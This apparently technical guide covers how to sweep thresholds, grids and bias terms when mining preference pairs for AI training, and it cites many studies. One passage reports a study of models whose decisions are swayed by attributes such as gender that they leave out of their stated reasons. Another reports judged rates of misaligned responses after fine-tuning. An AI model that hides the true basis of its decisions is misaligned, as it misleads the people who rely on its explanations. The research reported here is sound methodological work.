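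The step size of a grading scale is a poor substitute for measuring the noise in its scores. Yang and colleagues set ε to 0.25 because their two benchmark judges graded in steps of 0.25, and they treated any smaller difference as measurement noise. But the two judges differed by more than 0.25 on over half of the 2,000 responses, and by 0.54 on average. Some of this disagreement comes from a consistent difference in the judges' standards, not from noise between repeated gradings, and averaging the two judges' scores reduces the rest. Even so, the actual noise could well exceed one step of the scale.

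A judge that always returns the same score for the same input has no repeat noise. Its score may still change when the builder rewords the instructions slightly, and the builder can use that variation instead.

If rescoring is impractical, the builder can set thresholds at quantiles of the saved scores, for example so that each step removes another 10% of the default pairs. This works on any score scale and ensures that each step changes the dataset. The builder should convert the quantiles to fixed numbers once, using the default data, because recomputing them at every setting would keep the share of pairs constant, as with UltraMix's percentile cut-offs.

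### One setting at a time, or a grid

The simplest sweep changes one setting at a time and leaves the others at their defaults. With four settings and five values each, it needs 17 runs, including the default. A full grid, which tests every combination, needs 625. That is usually too many if each run involves training a model, but re-applying a rule to saved scores takes so little compute that the full grid is practical.

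The grid matters because settings can interact. Take an invented dataset of 1,000 prompts, each with one plain response and one formatted as a bulleted list. The raw scores fall into three groups:

- 400 prompts: plain 8, formatted 3
- 200 prompts: plain 7, formatted 6
- 400 prompts: plain 3, formatted 8

The default rule requires a gap of 3 and adds no bias. The builder considers lowering the gap to 1 and giving formatted responses a bonus of 2. The sweep tests the claim that the bonus never reverses the scorer's ranking.

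| Minimum gap | Bonus | Pairs kept | Formatted response chosen | Chosen response has the lower raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 800 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 800 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 60% | 200 |

Lowering the required gap alone admits the 200 close pairs with the plain response chosen, as scored. Adding the bonus alone changes no pair, because the close pairs still fall short of the required gap. When the builder makes both changes, the formatted response in each close pair rises from 6 to 8, one point above the plain response, so the pair is admitted with the formatted response chosen. The claim therefore fails for 200 pairs, and changing one setting at a time would not have revealed this.

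Changing one setting at a time would also have mispredicted the share of formatted winners. Lowering the gap alone cut that share by 10 percentage points and the bonus alone didn't change it, so adding the two effects predicts 40% when both are changed. The actual share is 60%. The pair count doesn't reveal the error, because here it depends only on the gap.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) provides a real grid, though for image classification. Classifiers often rely on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. To reduce this reliance, Mertia and colleagues use two similarity thresholds to select pairs of training images. Two images from different classes form a pair if their similarity is above the first threshold, and two from the same class form a pair if it is below the second. Training then pushes the images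 in different-class pairs apart and pulls those in same-class pairs together, and two *margins* set how far.

Mertia and colleagues varied both thresholds together on four benchmarks. In each cell of the grid, they averaged results over four random choices of margins and reported the spread. With five values per setting, this design would need 100 runs instead of 625 and would still test whether the thresholds work under more than one choice of margins. They report that a broad region around the selected thresholds performed within a few points of the best cell, and that the spread was largest where the thresholds left very few pairs. Since the method has no designer's bias term, the grid can't show how a threshold and a bias interact.

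Another experiment by Mertia and colleagues does contain a large interaction. They trained with each part of the method alone and with both, and turned the margins on and off. Without margins, training keeps pushing or pulling every pair. These are the accuracies on the worst group, where both misleading cues point the wrong way:

| Training objective | Without margins | With margins |
|---|---|---|
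| Push only | 58.06% | 48.39% |
| Pull only | 61.29% | 6.45% |
| Push and pull | 79.03% | 83.87% |

Margins did harm when used with either part of the method alone, severely in one case, but came with a small gain when both parts were present. Anyone who had tested them with only one part would have rejected them. The gain is less certain than the losses. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/62, so the worst group probably contains 62 images, and the 4.84-point gain would be three of them.

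### What to record at each setting

No single measure catches everything, and all of the following are cheap once the log exists.

| Measure | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pair count | Total pairs kept | How much data the setting costs or adds |
| Gap distribution | Several quantiles of the score gap, not just the mean | Whether the setting mostly affects close pairs |
| Jaccard overlap | Pairs in both this set and the default set, divided by pairs in either | Replacement of pairs behind a steady count |
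| Label flips | Pairs in both sets with chosen and rejected exchanged | Settings that reverse the training signal |
| Prompts lost | Prompts with a pair in the default set but none here | Questions on which the model no longer trains |
| Mix | Share of each topic, and of each response type among chosen and rejected responses | Drift towards one subject or format |

When computing the overlap, a pair should count as the same pair whichever response won. Otherwise a label flip would be counted as one lost pair and one new one.

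Comparing every setting only with the default can miss a reversal. In the invented example, the two settings with a gap of 1 each share 800 of 1,000 pairs with the default and show no label flips against it, because the 200 close pairs aren't in the default set. Comparing those two settings with each other gives 200 flips, so the builder should also compare neighbouring cells of the grid.

The mix of selected pairs deserves more attention than it usually gets, since a threshold can change it drastically. On one benchmark, Mertia and colleagues started with 16 million pairs of images from different classes, of which 18.1% shared at least one misleading cue. Their similarity threshold kept 986 pairs, and 94.8% of those shared a cue. The cues were the background and an extra object in the picture. Each was shared by 9.5% of the original pairs, but among the selected pairs 82.8% shared a background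 and only 59.7% shared an extra object. Mertia and colleagues wanted pairs of this kind, but a builder of preference data could get a similar concentration by accident, for example if a high floor left mostly short factual questions on which the scorer gives full marks. The image study used cue labels only to check the selection, not to mine the pairs. For preference pairs, labelling a few hundred by hand may be enough for this check.

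### Retrain at a few settings, with equal-size controls

Training at every cell of a grid usually takes too much compute. The builder can skip any setting whose pairs match those of a setting already trained, and prioritize the settings most likely to overturn the conclusion, which are those with the lowest overlap with the default, the most label flips or the largest shift in the mix. Including one setting close to the default also helps, because if even that one changes the result noticeably, chance may be responsible.

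Changing a threshold alters both which pairs the model sees and how many. To separate the two effects, the builder should also train on random subsets of the default data that match the size of the stricter set. Suppose the default has 10,000 pairs and produces a benchmark score of 63, while a stricter threshold keeps 4,000 pairs and produces 62. The threshold seems not to matter. If models trained on random sets of 4,000 default pairs average 58, however, losing data cost 5 points and better selection recovered 4 of them. If the random subsets also score 62, neither the selection nor the loss of data had much effect. (These scores are invented.)

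For a looser threshold, the controls are random subsets of the larger set, cut to the size of the default set. With both stricter and looser thresholds, the runs being compared should have the same number of training steps. A model that goes through 4,000 pairs once gets fewer updates than one that goes through 10,000 pairs once, and that alone can change the result. Several random subsets are better than one, because a single draw may be unrepresentative.

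The best method in *Not Worth Another Token* cut research agents' use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by up to 73% with little loss in quality. The methods might be good at identifying what to discard, or the agents might have been searching so much that a smaller search with no clever selection would have done as well. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls a shallow search with a matched budget an important control for future work.

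### Candidates that were never scored

A sweep can use only the scores in the log. *Privacy Washing* could test similarity cut-offs only from 0.50 upwards, because its judges saw no pairs below that value. The 0.50 cut-off excluded 441 of the 704 pairs that an earlier filter had flagged as possible contradictions in the newer collection, and 1,118 of 1,781 in the older one. Many confirmed cases lay just above 0.50, so the sweep may have missed others just below it.

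Seven months later, the author repeated the study with new extraction and judging models, and the judges also assessed pairs below the cut-off. Under the original rule, 13.0% of the newer policies contained a contradiction, close to the 12.2% found the first time. Including the less similar pairs raised the figure to 20.3%, and to 40.9% in the older collection. Judges confirmed the added pairs at rates of the same order as the rest, so the cut-off had been discarding contradictions rather than noise. A sweep that only raised the cut-off could have shown a stable result while missing the increase from 13.0% to 20.3%.

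When Yang and colleagues tightened ε from 0.25 to 0.125 or 0, they reused the old judgements because the equal-quality pairs were a subset of those they already had. When they loosened it to 0.50 and 0.75, new pairs qualified and the judges had to compare them. A builder who plans to loosen a threshold should allow for these extra comparisons and use the same version of the judge. Otherwise the old and new judgements may differ for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

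If a pipeline scores each response separately, the builder can form any pair and lower the minimum gap without further scoring. This works only if the pipeline saved all the scores, not just the best and worst for each prompt. A bonus lowers the effective floor, so it may also admit responses that the log left out.

If scoring every candidate is impractical, a random sample of a few hundred from below the cut-off is usually enough to tell whether the cut-off excludes many good pairs.

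### Ties at the boundary

Scorers that use whole numbers give many responses the same score. If a threshold equals one of these scores, many responses will be classified differently depending on whether the rule includes the boundary.

Gupta and colleagues counted a response as misaligned if a judge graded its coherence above 50 and its alignment with human values below 30, both out of 100. By this definition, 26.87% of responses from a model fine-tuned on a legal dataset were misaligned. Including responses with an alignment grade of exactly 30 raised the rate to 42.00%, with the same responses and judge. The same change raised the rate from 3.72% to 9.62% for a model trained on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences.

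Gupta and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's most likely grade with the average of all possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Few averages fall exactly on 30, and the rate for the legal dataset was 32.71% whether or not grades of exactly 30 were included. Some providers don't release these probabilities, and Gupta and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-5 mini. The method also doesn't settle where the cut-off belongs, and many of the responses that had tied at 30 are probably still close to it.

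When a mining rule uses whole-number scores, changing "a gap of at least 2" to "a gap of more than 2" raises the minimum gap from 2 to 3. Two builders could therefore both report a threshold of 2 and mine quite different datasets. Gupta and colleagues include the treatment of the boundary in their checklist for authors. For mined data, it would also help to report how many pairs fall exactly on each threshold.

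Rounding errors in decimal scores can exclude pairs that meet the threshold. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.7 − 0.4 comes out slightly below 0.3, so a pair with exactly the required gap of 0.3 fails the threshold test. Adding a bias term such as 0.1 can introduce more of these errors. Storing scores as whole numbers of hundredths avoids them.

### Define the stable interval in advance

Without a criterion set beforehand, almost any sweep can look stable. The "few points" in Mertia and colleagues' description of their grid, for instance, could mean two or six. *Not Worth Another Token* does better with its 2% rule. If $Q(\tau)$ is the quality at threshold $\tau$ and $\tau_{\text{pub}}$ is the published threshold, a setting passes if

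$$Q(\tau) \ge 0.98\,Q(\tau_{\text{pub}})$$

The paper used this rule to find the stable interval around the published threshold for five methods of discarding material, with five thresholds each:

| Method | Published threshold | Tested range | Stable interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal marginal relevance | 0.35 | 0.10–0.40 | 0.10–0.40 |
| Geometric residual novelty | 0.85 | 0.65–0.90 | 0.85 only |
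| Centroid drift | 0.03 | 0.005–0.085 | 0.005–0.03 |
| Determinantal point process | 0.30 | 0.05–0.40 | 0.05–0.30 |
| Submodular coverage | 0.05 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.01–0.08 |

The paper concludes that the published settings lie within stable regions, but for geometric residual novelty that region contains only the published threshold. Quality fell by 4.90% at the next threshold down and by 2.19% at the next one up. The published thresholds for centroid drift and the determinantal point process are at the upper edge of their stable regions, and quality fell by 4.34% and 5.75% respectively at the next step up. This is what we would expect if someone had raised each threshold until quality began to fall. The rule only requires the published value to lie in the stable interval, but a builder who has a choice should pick a value near the middle.

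Some of these verdicts may be noise, since each figure is an average over only ten queries. With maximal marginal relevance, token use was the same at all five thresholds, so the threshold was probably not affecting what the agent discarded. Yet quality varied by 3.24%, more than the 2% the rule allows. With geometric residual novelty, quality dips at a threshold of 0.80 and fully recovers at 0.85, which also looks more like chance than an effect of the threshold.

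A tolerance has to be larger than the ordinary variation between runs. If repeated runs at one setting have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A rule that allows a drop of 1 point will then fail a harmless setting about 24% of the time, assuming roughly normal variation. Averaging four runs at each setting cuts this to about 8%.

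The tolerance should also depend on the conclusion being tested rather than on a round percentage. A 2% loss on a benchmark score of 60 is 1.2 points, which is almost a quarter of the gain from preference training if the model scored 55 before it. If a builder claims a lead of at least 3 points and measures a lead of 5, the claim still holds after a loss of up to 2 points.

The rule in *Not Worth Another Token* counts only losses, which suits a claim that quality holds up, but a claim that the threshold makes no difference needs limits on both gains and losses. An interval that is stable on one measure may be unstable on another. Within the stable interval of the determinantal point process, for example, token use ranged from 134,000 to 391,000 per query. A preference dataset could keep the same benchmark score across a range of thresholds while its mix of topics changed completely, so the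 builder should set a separate tolerance for each measure that the conclusion depends on.

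## What stable pair counts and score gaps can and cannot show

The pair count and the mean score gap are the easiest numbers to report from a sweep. Both can stay nearly the same when the settings change, and a simple model helps to show when this means that the settings hardly matter. The model assumes that score differences follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Its figures are calculations, not measurements from any study.

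### Moving the threshold

Suppose again that each prompt has one plain response and one formatted as a bulleted list. Let $D$ be the formatted response's score minus the plain one's, in units that give $D$ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The program keeps a pair if the two scores differ by at least $\delta$ in either direction. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ for the height of the bell curve at $z$. The share of pairs that the program keeps is then

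$$P(D \ge \delta) + P(D \le -\delta) = 2\,\big(1 - \Phi(\delta)\big)$$

The mean gap among the kept pairs is the average of $D$ over the part of the curve above $\delta$ (the part below $-\delta$ is its mirror image). Since the slope of $\varphi$ at $x$ is $-x\varphi(x)$, the integral is simple:

$$\frac{\int_\delta^\infty x\,\varphi(x)\,dx}{1 - \Phi(\delta)} = \frac{\varphi(\delta)}{1 - \Phi(\delta)}$$

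| Minimum gap $\delta$ | Share kept | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36.8% | 1.45 |
| 1.0 | 31.7% | 1.53 |
| 1.1 | 27.1% | 1.61 |

Moving the threshold by 10% changes the count by about 15% and the mean gap by about 5%. The mean gap changes less because most kept pairs lie only a little above the threshold, wherever the builder sets it. Raising the threshold always raises the mean gap because it removes the pairs with the smallest gaps, so an increase from 1.53 to 1.61 under a stricter threshold doesn't show that the data improved.

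When only the threshold changes, though, we can work out from the pair counts how much the datasets overlap. Every pair with a gap of at least 1.1 also has a gap of at least 1.0, so the stricter dataset lies entirely inside the looser one. Their Jaccard overlap is therefore the ratio of the two counts, 27.1 to 31.7, or 0.86. If the count had barely changed, the pairs would have been nearly the same too.

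This is no longer true if the builder raises one threshold while lowering another, or if the program draws at random from the eligible pairs. It isn't true for a bias term either.

### Adding a bias term

If $\delta$ stays at 1.0 and every formatted response gets a bonus $b$, the program keeps a pair when $D + b$ is at least 1 or at most −1.

| Bonus $b$ | Pairs kept per 10,000 | Mean adjusted gap | Formatted response chosen | Overlap with original set |
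|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,173 | 1.53 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 3,197 | 1.53 | 58% | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 3,269 | 1.54 | 65% | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 3,550 | 1.58 | 77% | 0.55 |

With a bonus of 0.2, the formatted response wins 65% of the kept pairs instead of half, and the overlap with the original dataset is only 0.74. Yet the pair count rises by just 3% and the mean adjusted gap by 1%, changes that few builders would worry about.

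The count changes little because the pairs the bonus adds mostly offset those it removes. The bonus adds 532 pairs in which the formatted response led by between 0.8 and 1.0, and removes 436 in which the plain response led by between 1.0 and 1.2. The count rises by only 96, although 968 pairs have entered or left, and all of these changes shift the data towards formatting.

This near-cancellation follows from symmetry. With a bonus of $b$, the share of pairs kept is

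$$N(b) = \big[1 - \Phi(\delta - b)\big] + \big[1 - \Phi(\delta + b)\big]$$

Replacing $b$ with $-b$ only swaps the two terms, so $N(b) = N(-b)$, and the derivative, $\varphi(\delta - b) - \varphi(\delta + b)$, is zero at $b = 0$. A small bonus therefore changes the count by about $\delta\varphi(\delta)\,b^2$, while the share of candidates that enter or leave is about $2\varphi(\delta)\,b$. Halving the bonus cuts the change in the count to about a quarter but the turnover only to about half, so the count becomes a worse guide to the bonus's effect as the bonus shrinks.

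Checking for reversed labels wouldn't help here. A pair can appear in both datasets with its label flipped only if the bonus is at least $2\delta$, and every bonus in the table is smaller than $\delta$. Raw score gaps show the bonus's effect only weakly. At a bonus of 0.2, their mean falls by 3%, while the mean adjusted gap rises. The overlap and the share of formatted winners show the effect far more clearly.

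The cancellation only requires $D$ to be equally common near $\delta$ and near $-\delta$, so the distribution need not be normal. If the formatted responses already led by 0.5 on average, the same bonus of 0.2 would raise the count by 14%, because many more pairs would have a formatted lead just below the cut-off than a plain lead just above it. A count that hardly changes under a small bonus therefore suggests that the two kinds of response score about equally well near the cut-offs, not that the bonus is harmless.

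Unlike a true bonus, a one-sided allowance can add pairs but can't remove any. Tsai and colleagues' main rule normally required a chosen response to beat the rejected one by 2 points on GPT-4o's scale from 0 to 6. They reduced this to 1 point when the model's own response beat GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own responses highly. A true one-point bonus for the model would also have required GPT-4o's responses to win by 3 points, but the rule still required only 2. In the normal example, reducing the required lead from 1.0 to 0.8 for formatted winners alone would add the same 532 pairs and increase the count by 17%, which a builder would probably notice.

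### A scorer that ignores the text

These formulas do not depend on what the scores mean. A scorer could ignore the responses and draw each score at random from a normal distribution with a variance of ½. The difference between two such scores would have a variance of 1, so the program would keep 31.7% of pairs at a threshold of 1.0, with a mean gap of 1.53. Apart from chance variation, this scorer would reproduce every row of both tables, even though half of its labels would be wrong.

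A scorer that ranked every pair backwards would do the same, because $-D$ has the same distribution as $D$. So would a moderately good scorer. If its score differences have a correlation of 0.5 with true differences in quality, and both are normal, about 80% of the pairs kept at a threshold of 1.0 have the right label. The random scorer gets 50% of labels right and the backwards one gets none right, but no sweep of counts and gaps can distinguish the three. Scoring the responses twice would reveal the random scorer but not the backwards one. It would also miss a scorer that computed its numbers from, say, an arbitrary code for each text, because those scores would be perfectly repeatable but unrelated to quality.

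Real reward models are much better than random, but they can make errors that can't be detected from the scores alone. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) used a reward model to score answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially, and a non-trivial fraction of correct answers scored below incorrect answers to the same question. The researchers could remove those pairs because they knew the right answers. Mining by score alone would have labelled the incorrect answer in each pair as the preferred one, and the size of the score gap would not have exposed the error.

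Two experiments come close to testing the noise argument directly. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a way to train reward models using the strength of each preference as well as its direction. The researchers took a random share of the training examples and shuffled their strength values among themselves, which left the histogram of strengths unchanged. But with 50% of the examples shuffled, a version that measured strength by annotator agreement did worse than a baseline that didn't use strength. A variant that ranked only two examples at a time was much more robust, so the damage depends on the training method as well as the data.

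In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a scoring rule to Community Alignment, a dataset of human preferences from five countries. As a control, they flipped each label with a probability of one half and fitted the rule again. The overall size of the fitted weights hardly changed (from 1.136 to 1.124), but accuracy on new pairs dropped from 70.5% to 49.8%, about chance. The size of the weights therefore could not show whether the labels contained a preference signal.

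A sweep also cannot detect faults that arise after scoring. When Eldagla and colleagues reused the public code for an earlier method, they found that it stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a programming list, so the rejected responses reached the model with stray brackets and quotation marks. The fitted rule could pick the winner from the punctuation alone, and its accuracy was about 98%. With both responses in the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%. A pipeline with this fault would produce the same pair counts and score gaps as a sound one.

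Two datasets can have identical histograms of score gaps and still push the model in opposite directions, for example if the backwards scorer labelled one of them. Djuhera and colleagues point out that preference data enter DPO only through the distribution of margins. But those are the margins in the DPO loss, not the scorer's gaps, so this argument does not support relying on score gaps.

### Counts that can't change

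Some pair counts are stable because the selection rule fixes them. If a program pairs the best and worst of each prompt's responses and applies no threshold, it produces one pair per prompt with any scorer, apart from ties. Yu and colleagues' cap of four pairs per prompt has a similar effect whenever more than four pairs qualify. Some conditions can also make others redundant. If the chosen response must score at least 7 and the rejected one at most 3, every eligible pair has a gap of at least 4, so varying the minimum gap from 1 to 4 changes nothing.

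Requiring a judge to pick a winner, with no ties allowed, also fixes the number of pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers had language-model judges both score responses separately and choose between them. The average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. For both judges, the difference between the two sets of scores was not statistically significant. That test alone is weak evidence, since one response may be clearly better on some questions and the other on others. But on many individual questions with almost no score gap, the judge often changed its choice when asked again. A program that mined these choices would get a full set of pairs each time, including many in which the judge had almost no preference.

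*UrgentMOS* (2026) compares systems that predict which of two speech recordings sounds better. Some predict the preference directly, while others score each recording and declare a tie if the scores are close. As the tie threshold varied, the accuracy of the direct predictors stayed constant, while the accuracy of the score-based systems was highly sensitive to the change. The paper explains that the direct predictors don't use score differences, so the threshold never affects them. Their constant accuracy is therefore not evidence that any particular threshold is a good one.

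A total can also stay stable while its parts change. In Oh's sweeps, the overall share of fragile comparisons stayed stable on every benchmark while the individual tests' failure rates changed, possibly because a comparison that passes a loosened test can still fail another. Oh argues that the stable total shows fragility is a real feature of benchmark comparisons, not a product of the chosen thresholds. That is reasonable for the total, but a claim about which weakness is most common would need its own sweep.

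### What a steady count does establish

A steady pair count is evidence that the count doesn't change sharply near the chosen setting, as it could if many scores were tied there. A sweep can also reveal some mistakes, such as applying a threshold meant for a scale of 0 to 1 to scores from 0 to 100.

The size of the dataset is also predictable, even if the scorer is poor. Suppose a builder has 200,000 candidate pairs, one per prompt, and the normal model fits. A threshold of 1.0 would give about 63,500 pairs, with random variation of only a few hundred from one set of prompts to another. If the training budget allows for 50,000 pairs, the builder can raise the threshold to 1.15.

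For a real budget, it's safer to use the actual distribution of score differences than the normal formula. *BEACON* (2025) reports that rewards for several responses to one prompt are often roughly normally distributed, but that some prompts produce skewed distributions or outliers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that the scores need not be normal even after adjusting for each prompt's mean and variance. A normal curve may fit the highest scores better. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), the reward distributions for nine partial or complete solutions to competition maths problems were skewed and had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of each well. A strict floor on the chosen response's score falls in that upper range, so a curve fitted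 to the top scores might predict the floor's effect better than one fitted to all of them.

BEACON notes that the mean and variance of the rewards differ from prompt to prompt, which complicates pooling many prompts. Subtracting one score from another cancels the mean but not the variance. Suppose $D$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the prompts and 1.5 for the other half. At a threshold of 1.0, the second half supplies 92% of the pairs. The pair count may be perfectly predictable even though most of the training data come from the prompts with the most variable scores.

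The argument about bias terms also holds for skewed rewards. If the rewards for the two responses to a prompt are drawn independently from the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, whatever the distribution's shape. A small bonus will still change which pairs are selected much more than how many.

### When few scores lie near the cut-off

A steady pair count is much stronger evidence of robustness if hardly any candidates lie near the cut-off. A small change in a threshold or a bias term then adds or removes few pairs, so both the count and the set of selected pairs stay nearly the same.

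Reward models sometimes produce this pattern. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) collected 1,024 responses to each of nine GSM8K questions and found that the rewards for each question formed two clusters. In an invented example, the clusters are centered at 0 and 4, each with half the responses and a standard deviation of 0.5. Score differences then bunch around −4, 0 and 4. A minimum gap of 2 keeps 50.1% of pairs, lowering it by 10% keeps 50.5%, and raising it by 10% keeps 49.8%. A bonus of 0.4 for formatted responses, which is a fifth of the threshold like the 0.2 bonus in the normal example, leaves an overlap of 0.98 and raises the share of formatted winners only to 51%.

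The gap between the clusters may come from how the reward model was trained rather than from a real divide in quality. *Sample, Don't Search* suggests that Bradley–Terry training causes the pattern, because it pushes a reward model to separate preferred responses from the rest. With such a scorer, the exact threshold hardly matters, but the wrong responses may still be in the upper cluster.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, measured how many of their results lay near a cut-off. They looked for attributes, such as an applicant's gender, that sway a language model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. They discarded an attribute if the model cited it in more than 30% of responses. Across 2,247 combinations of attribute and model, 40.6% had citation rates of at most 10%, and 37.7% had rates above 50%. Only 11.1% had rates between 20% and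 40%, which the paper calls the sensitive zone. Lowering the cut-off to 20% would discard another 6% of the combinations, and raising it to 40% would retain another 5%.

If citation rates were spread evenly, 20% of the combinations would fall in that zone, so the cut-off lies in a relatively empty region. But the 6% is a share of all combinations, including those the filter already discards. By the paper's figures, between 47% and 57% pass at the original cut-off, so lowering it to 20% would remove 10–13% of those that pass. This loss is modest for such a large change in the cut-off, but not negligible.

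Arcuschin and colleagues also swept the cut-off on a hiring task. Across six models, 460 combinations passed at 30%, 416 at 20% and 367 at 10%. The paper describes these as statistically significant effects, but the counts match the total number of attributes left after the first filter. For Gemma 3 12B, for example, the sweep starts from 82 attributes described as significant, but another table shows that 26 attributes that passed the same filter were not significant. The final list for the six models has only 21 biases, and the sweep doesn't show whether any of them depends on the cut-off. The sweep also includes no attributes with rates above 30%, because the first filter had already removed them.

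It would have been better to track the conclusion itself, as Yang and colleagues did when they recalculated two judges' self-preference at every tolerance. Even at the strictest tolerance, zero, LongCat-Flash-Chat had a bias of 0.336 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.214, so neither conclusion changed. Arcuschin and colleagues do give some evidence of this kind for a loan task. On average, QwQ-32B cited its three reported biases in 5.3% of responses to one version of the application and 1.2% of responses to the other, so those biases would probably still be reported at a cut-off of 20%.

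Having few scores near the cut-off doesn't protect against errors by the scorer. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 hidden biases in a model, their pipeline missed six. In all six cases, the language model that checked the reasons had wrongly judged that they cited the attribute.

### Can different pairs teach the same thing?

If the number of pairs stays steady but the pairs themselves change, the change may not matter, because preference training aims to teach a general rule and many different sets of examples can teach the same one. Tsai and colleagues' margin sweep is consistent with this, since the model's win rate barely changed as nearly all the pairs were removed.

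Eldagla and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their scoring rule is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers that a reward model produces internally for each response. They divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a separate set of weights to each. The cosine between the two sets, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.372, so the weights differed considerably. But the scores they gave to new pairs had a correlation of 0.924, and their accuracy on the second half's pairs was almost identical.

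Two fits can have very different weights and still give similar scores, because some weights hardly affect the scores. In an invented example, a rule has two uncorrelated features, and the first has three times the standard deviation of the second. One fit gives them weights of 3 and 2, and another gives them 3 and −2. The cosine between the two sets of weights is only 0.38, but the scores have a correlation of 0.91 because the fits disagree only on the feature that varies less.

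The two halves had no users in common, so their pair-level overlap was zero, far below the 0.74 in the bias example. Low overlap alone is clearly not proof that training will produce a different result. Other comparisons in the same paper show where this reassurance ends:

| Scoring rules compared | Cosine | Score correlation | Accuracy on Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half and second half of users | 0.372 | 0.924 | 67.0% and 67.2% |
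| Community Alignment fit and original reward model | 0.055 | 0.749 | 70.5% and 63.6% |
| Community Alignment fit and PRISM fit | 0.033 | 0.610 | 70.5% and 59.8% |

PRISM is another dataset of human preferences, with participants from 75 countries. The rule fitted to PRISM did worse on Community Alignment than the original reward model. Fitting to different samples from one population produced almost the same rule, but fitting to samples from a different population did not.

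Community Alignment was also a favourable case. Eldagla and colleagues found that adding individual preferences to the shared rule didn't improve its predictions, so the method could learn nearly as much from either half of the data as from all of it. The labels came from people instead of an automatic scorer, and the researchers fitted weights to a frozen reward model without training a language model. If only a few hundred pairs in a dataset demonstrate a rare but important behaviour, halving the dataset might leave too few to learn it from.

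The bias term is harder to defend on these grounds because all its changes favour formatted responses. The bonus of 0.2 adds only pairs with formatted winners and removes only pairs with plain ones, whereas splitting the users changes the training examples without deliberately favouring any kind of response. A Bradley–Terry model given only the format would learn no preference from the original pairs. From the new pairs, it would learn a score advantage of 0.61 for formatted responses, which corresponds to a 65% probability of preferring them to plain ones.

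A builder can test for a preference for formatting by training one model on each dataset and comparing the two models on responses that differ only in formatting. Ordinary held-out pairs are less suitable because their responses usually differ in many other ways, which could easily hide a small preference for formatting.

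## Whether a larger score gap makes a better training signal

Pairs with larger score gaps might be better training data, because the scorer is less likely to have ranked the two responses in the wrong order. Several research groups have tested this by training models on pairs with different gaps. Some found that the largest gaps worked best, some found that a middle range did, and others found that the gap mattered little compared with the quality of the chosen response. Most of the tests changed other things along with the gap, which explains much of the disagreement.

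### What else changes with the gap

A higher minimum gap leaves fewer pairs, and therefore fewer updates unless the builder fixes the number of training steps. At 128 pairs per update, one pass through 30,000 pairs gives 234 updates, while one pass through 3,000 gives 23.

The mix of prompts changes too, because some kinds of prompt rarely produce large gaps. An experiment in *COIG-P* shows how much this could matter. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.96 out of 10 on AlignBench before preference training. Training on only the pairs about continuing novels raised its score to 5.29, but training on only the coding pairs lowered it to 4.72. A threshold that removed mostly coding pairs could therefore improve the model even if the gap itself had no effect. (The two sets contain 34,483 and 40,213 pairs, so size is unlikely to explain the difference.)

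Larger gaps should also mean fewer wrong labels. To see how many fewer, suppose that scores and true quality are both normally distributed across the responses to a prompt, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Given two scores that differ by $d$, the expected difference in quality is $0.5d$, and the standard deviation around it is $\sqrt{2 \times (1 - 0.5^2)} = 1.22$. The chance that the label is right is therefore

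$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5\,d}{1.22}\right)$$

which is 66% for a gap of 1, 79% for a gap of 2 and 89% for a gap of 3. These figures are calculations, not measurements, but they show why pairs with small gaps might be poor training data.

Finally, the chosen responses get better. A chosen response's score is half the sum of the pair's two scores plus half their difference. If the scores are independent and normal with the same variance, the sum doesn't depend on the difference, so

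$$\mathbb{E}[s_w \mid s_w - s_l = d] = \mu + \frac{d}{2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score. In a pair with a gap of 3, the chosen response scores a full point higher on average than in a pair with a gap of 1, and the rejected response scores a point lower. A sweep over gaps is therefore also a sweep over the quality of the chosen response, unless the researchers prevent it.

### The smallest gaps

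Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, report results that favour larger gaps. Their prompts contain several constraints, such as a word limit, and a language model checks each response against each constraint. They define the gap as the number of constraints on which two responses differ, not the difference in their total scores. If one response meets only the first three of six constraints and another meets only the last three, their totals are equal but their gap is 6.

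Ordinary pairs of this kind can mislead training, because the chosen response may break a constraint that the rejected one meets. Huang and colleagues solve this by rewriting the prompt. If the chosen response breaks a constraint of "fewer than 200 words", they change the constraint to "at least 200 words". After these reversals, the chosen response meets every constraint according to the checker, so its measured quality is the same at every score gap.

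They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of 5,000 pairs. The table shows the average of the three measures they report for each benchmark. Both benchmarks test whether a model follows instructions over several turns of conversation.

| Gap | SysBench | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4 | 67.0 |
| 2 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| 3 or more | 65.7 | 68.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models trained on larger gaps consistently did better. Models trained on the largest gaps did beat those trained on the smallest on all six measures. But a gap of 2 did slightly better than a gap of 3 or more on two of the three SysBench measures, so the case for going beyond 2 rests on Multi-IF.

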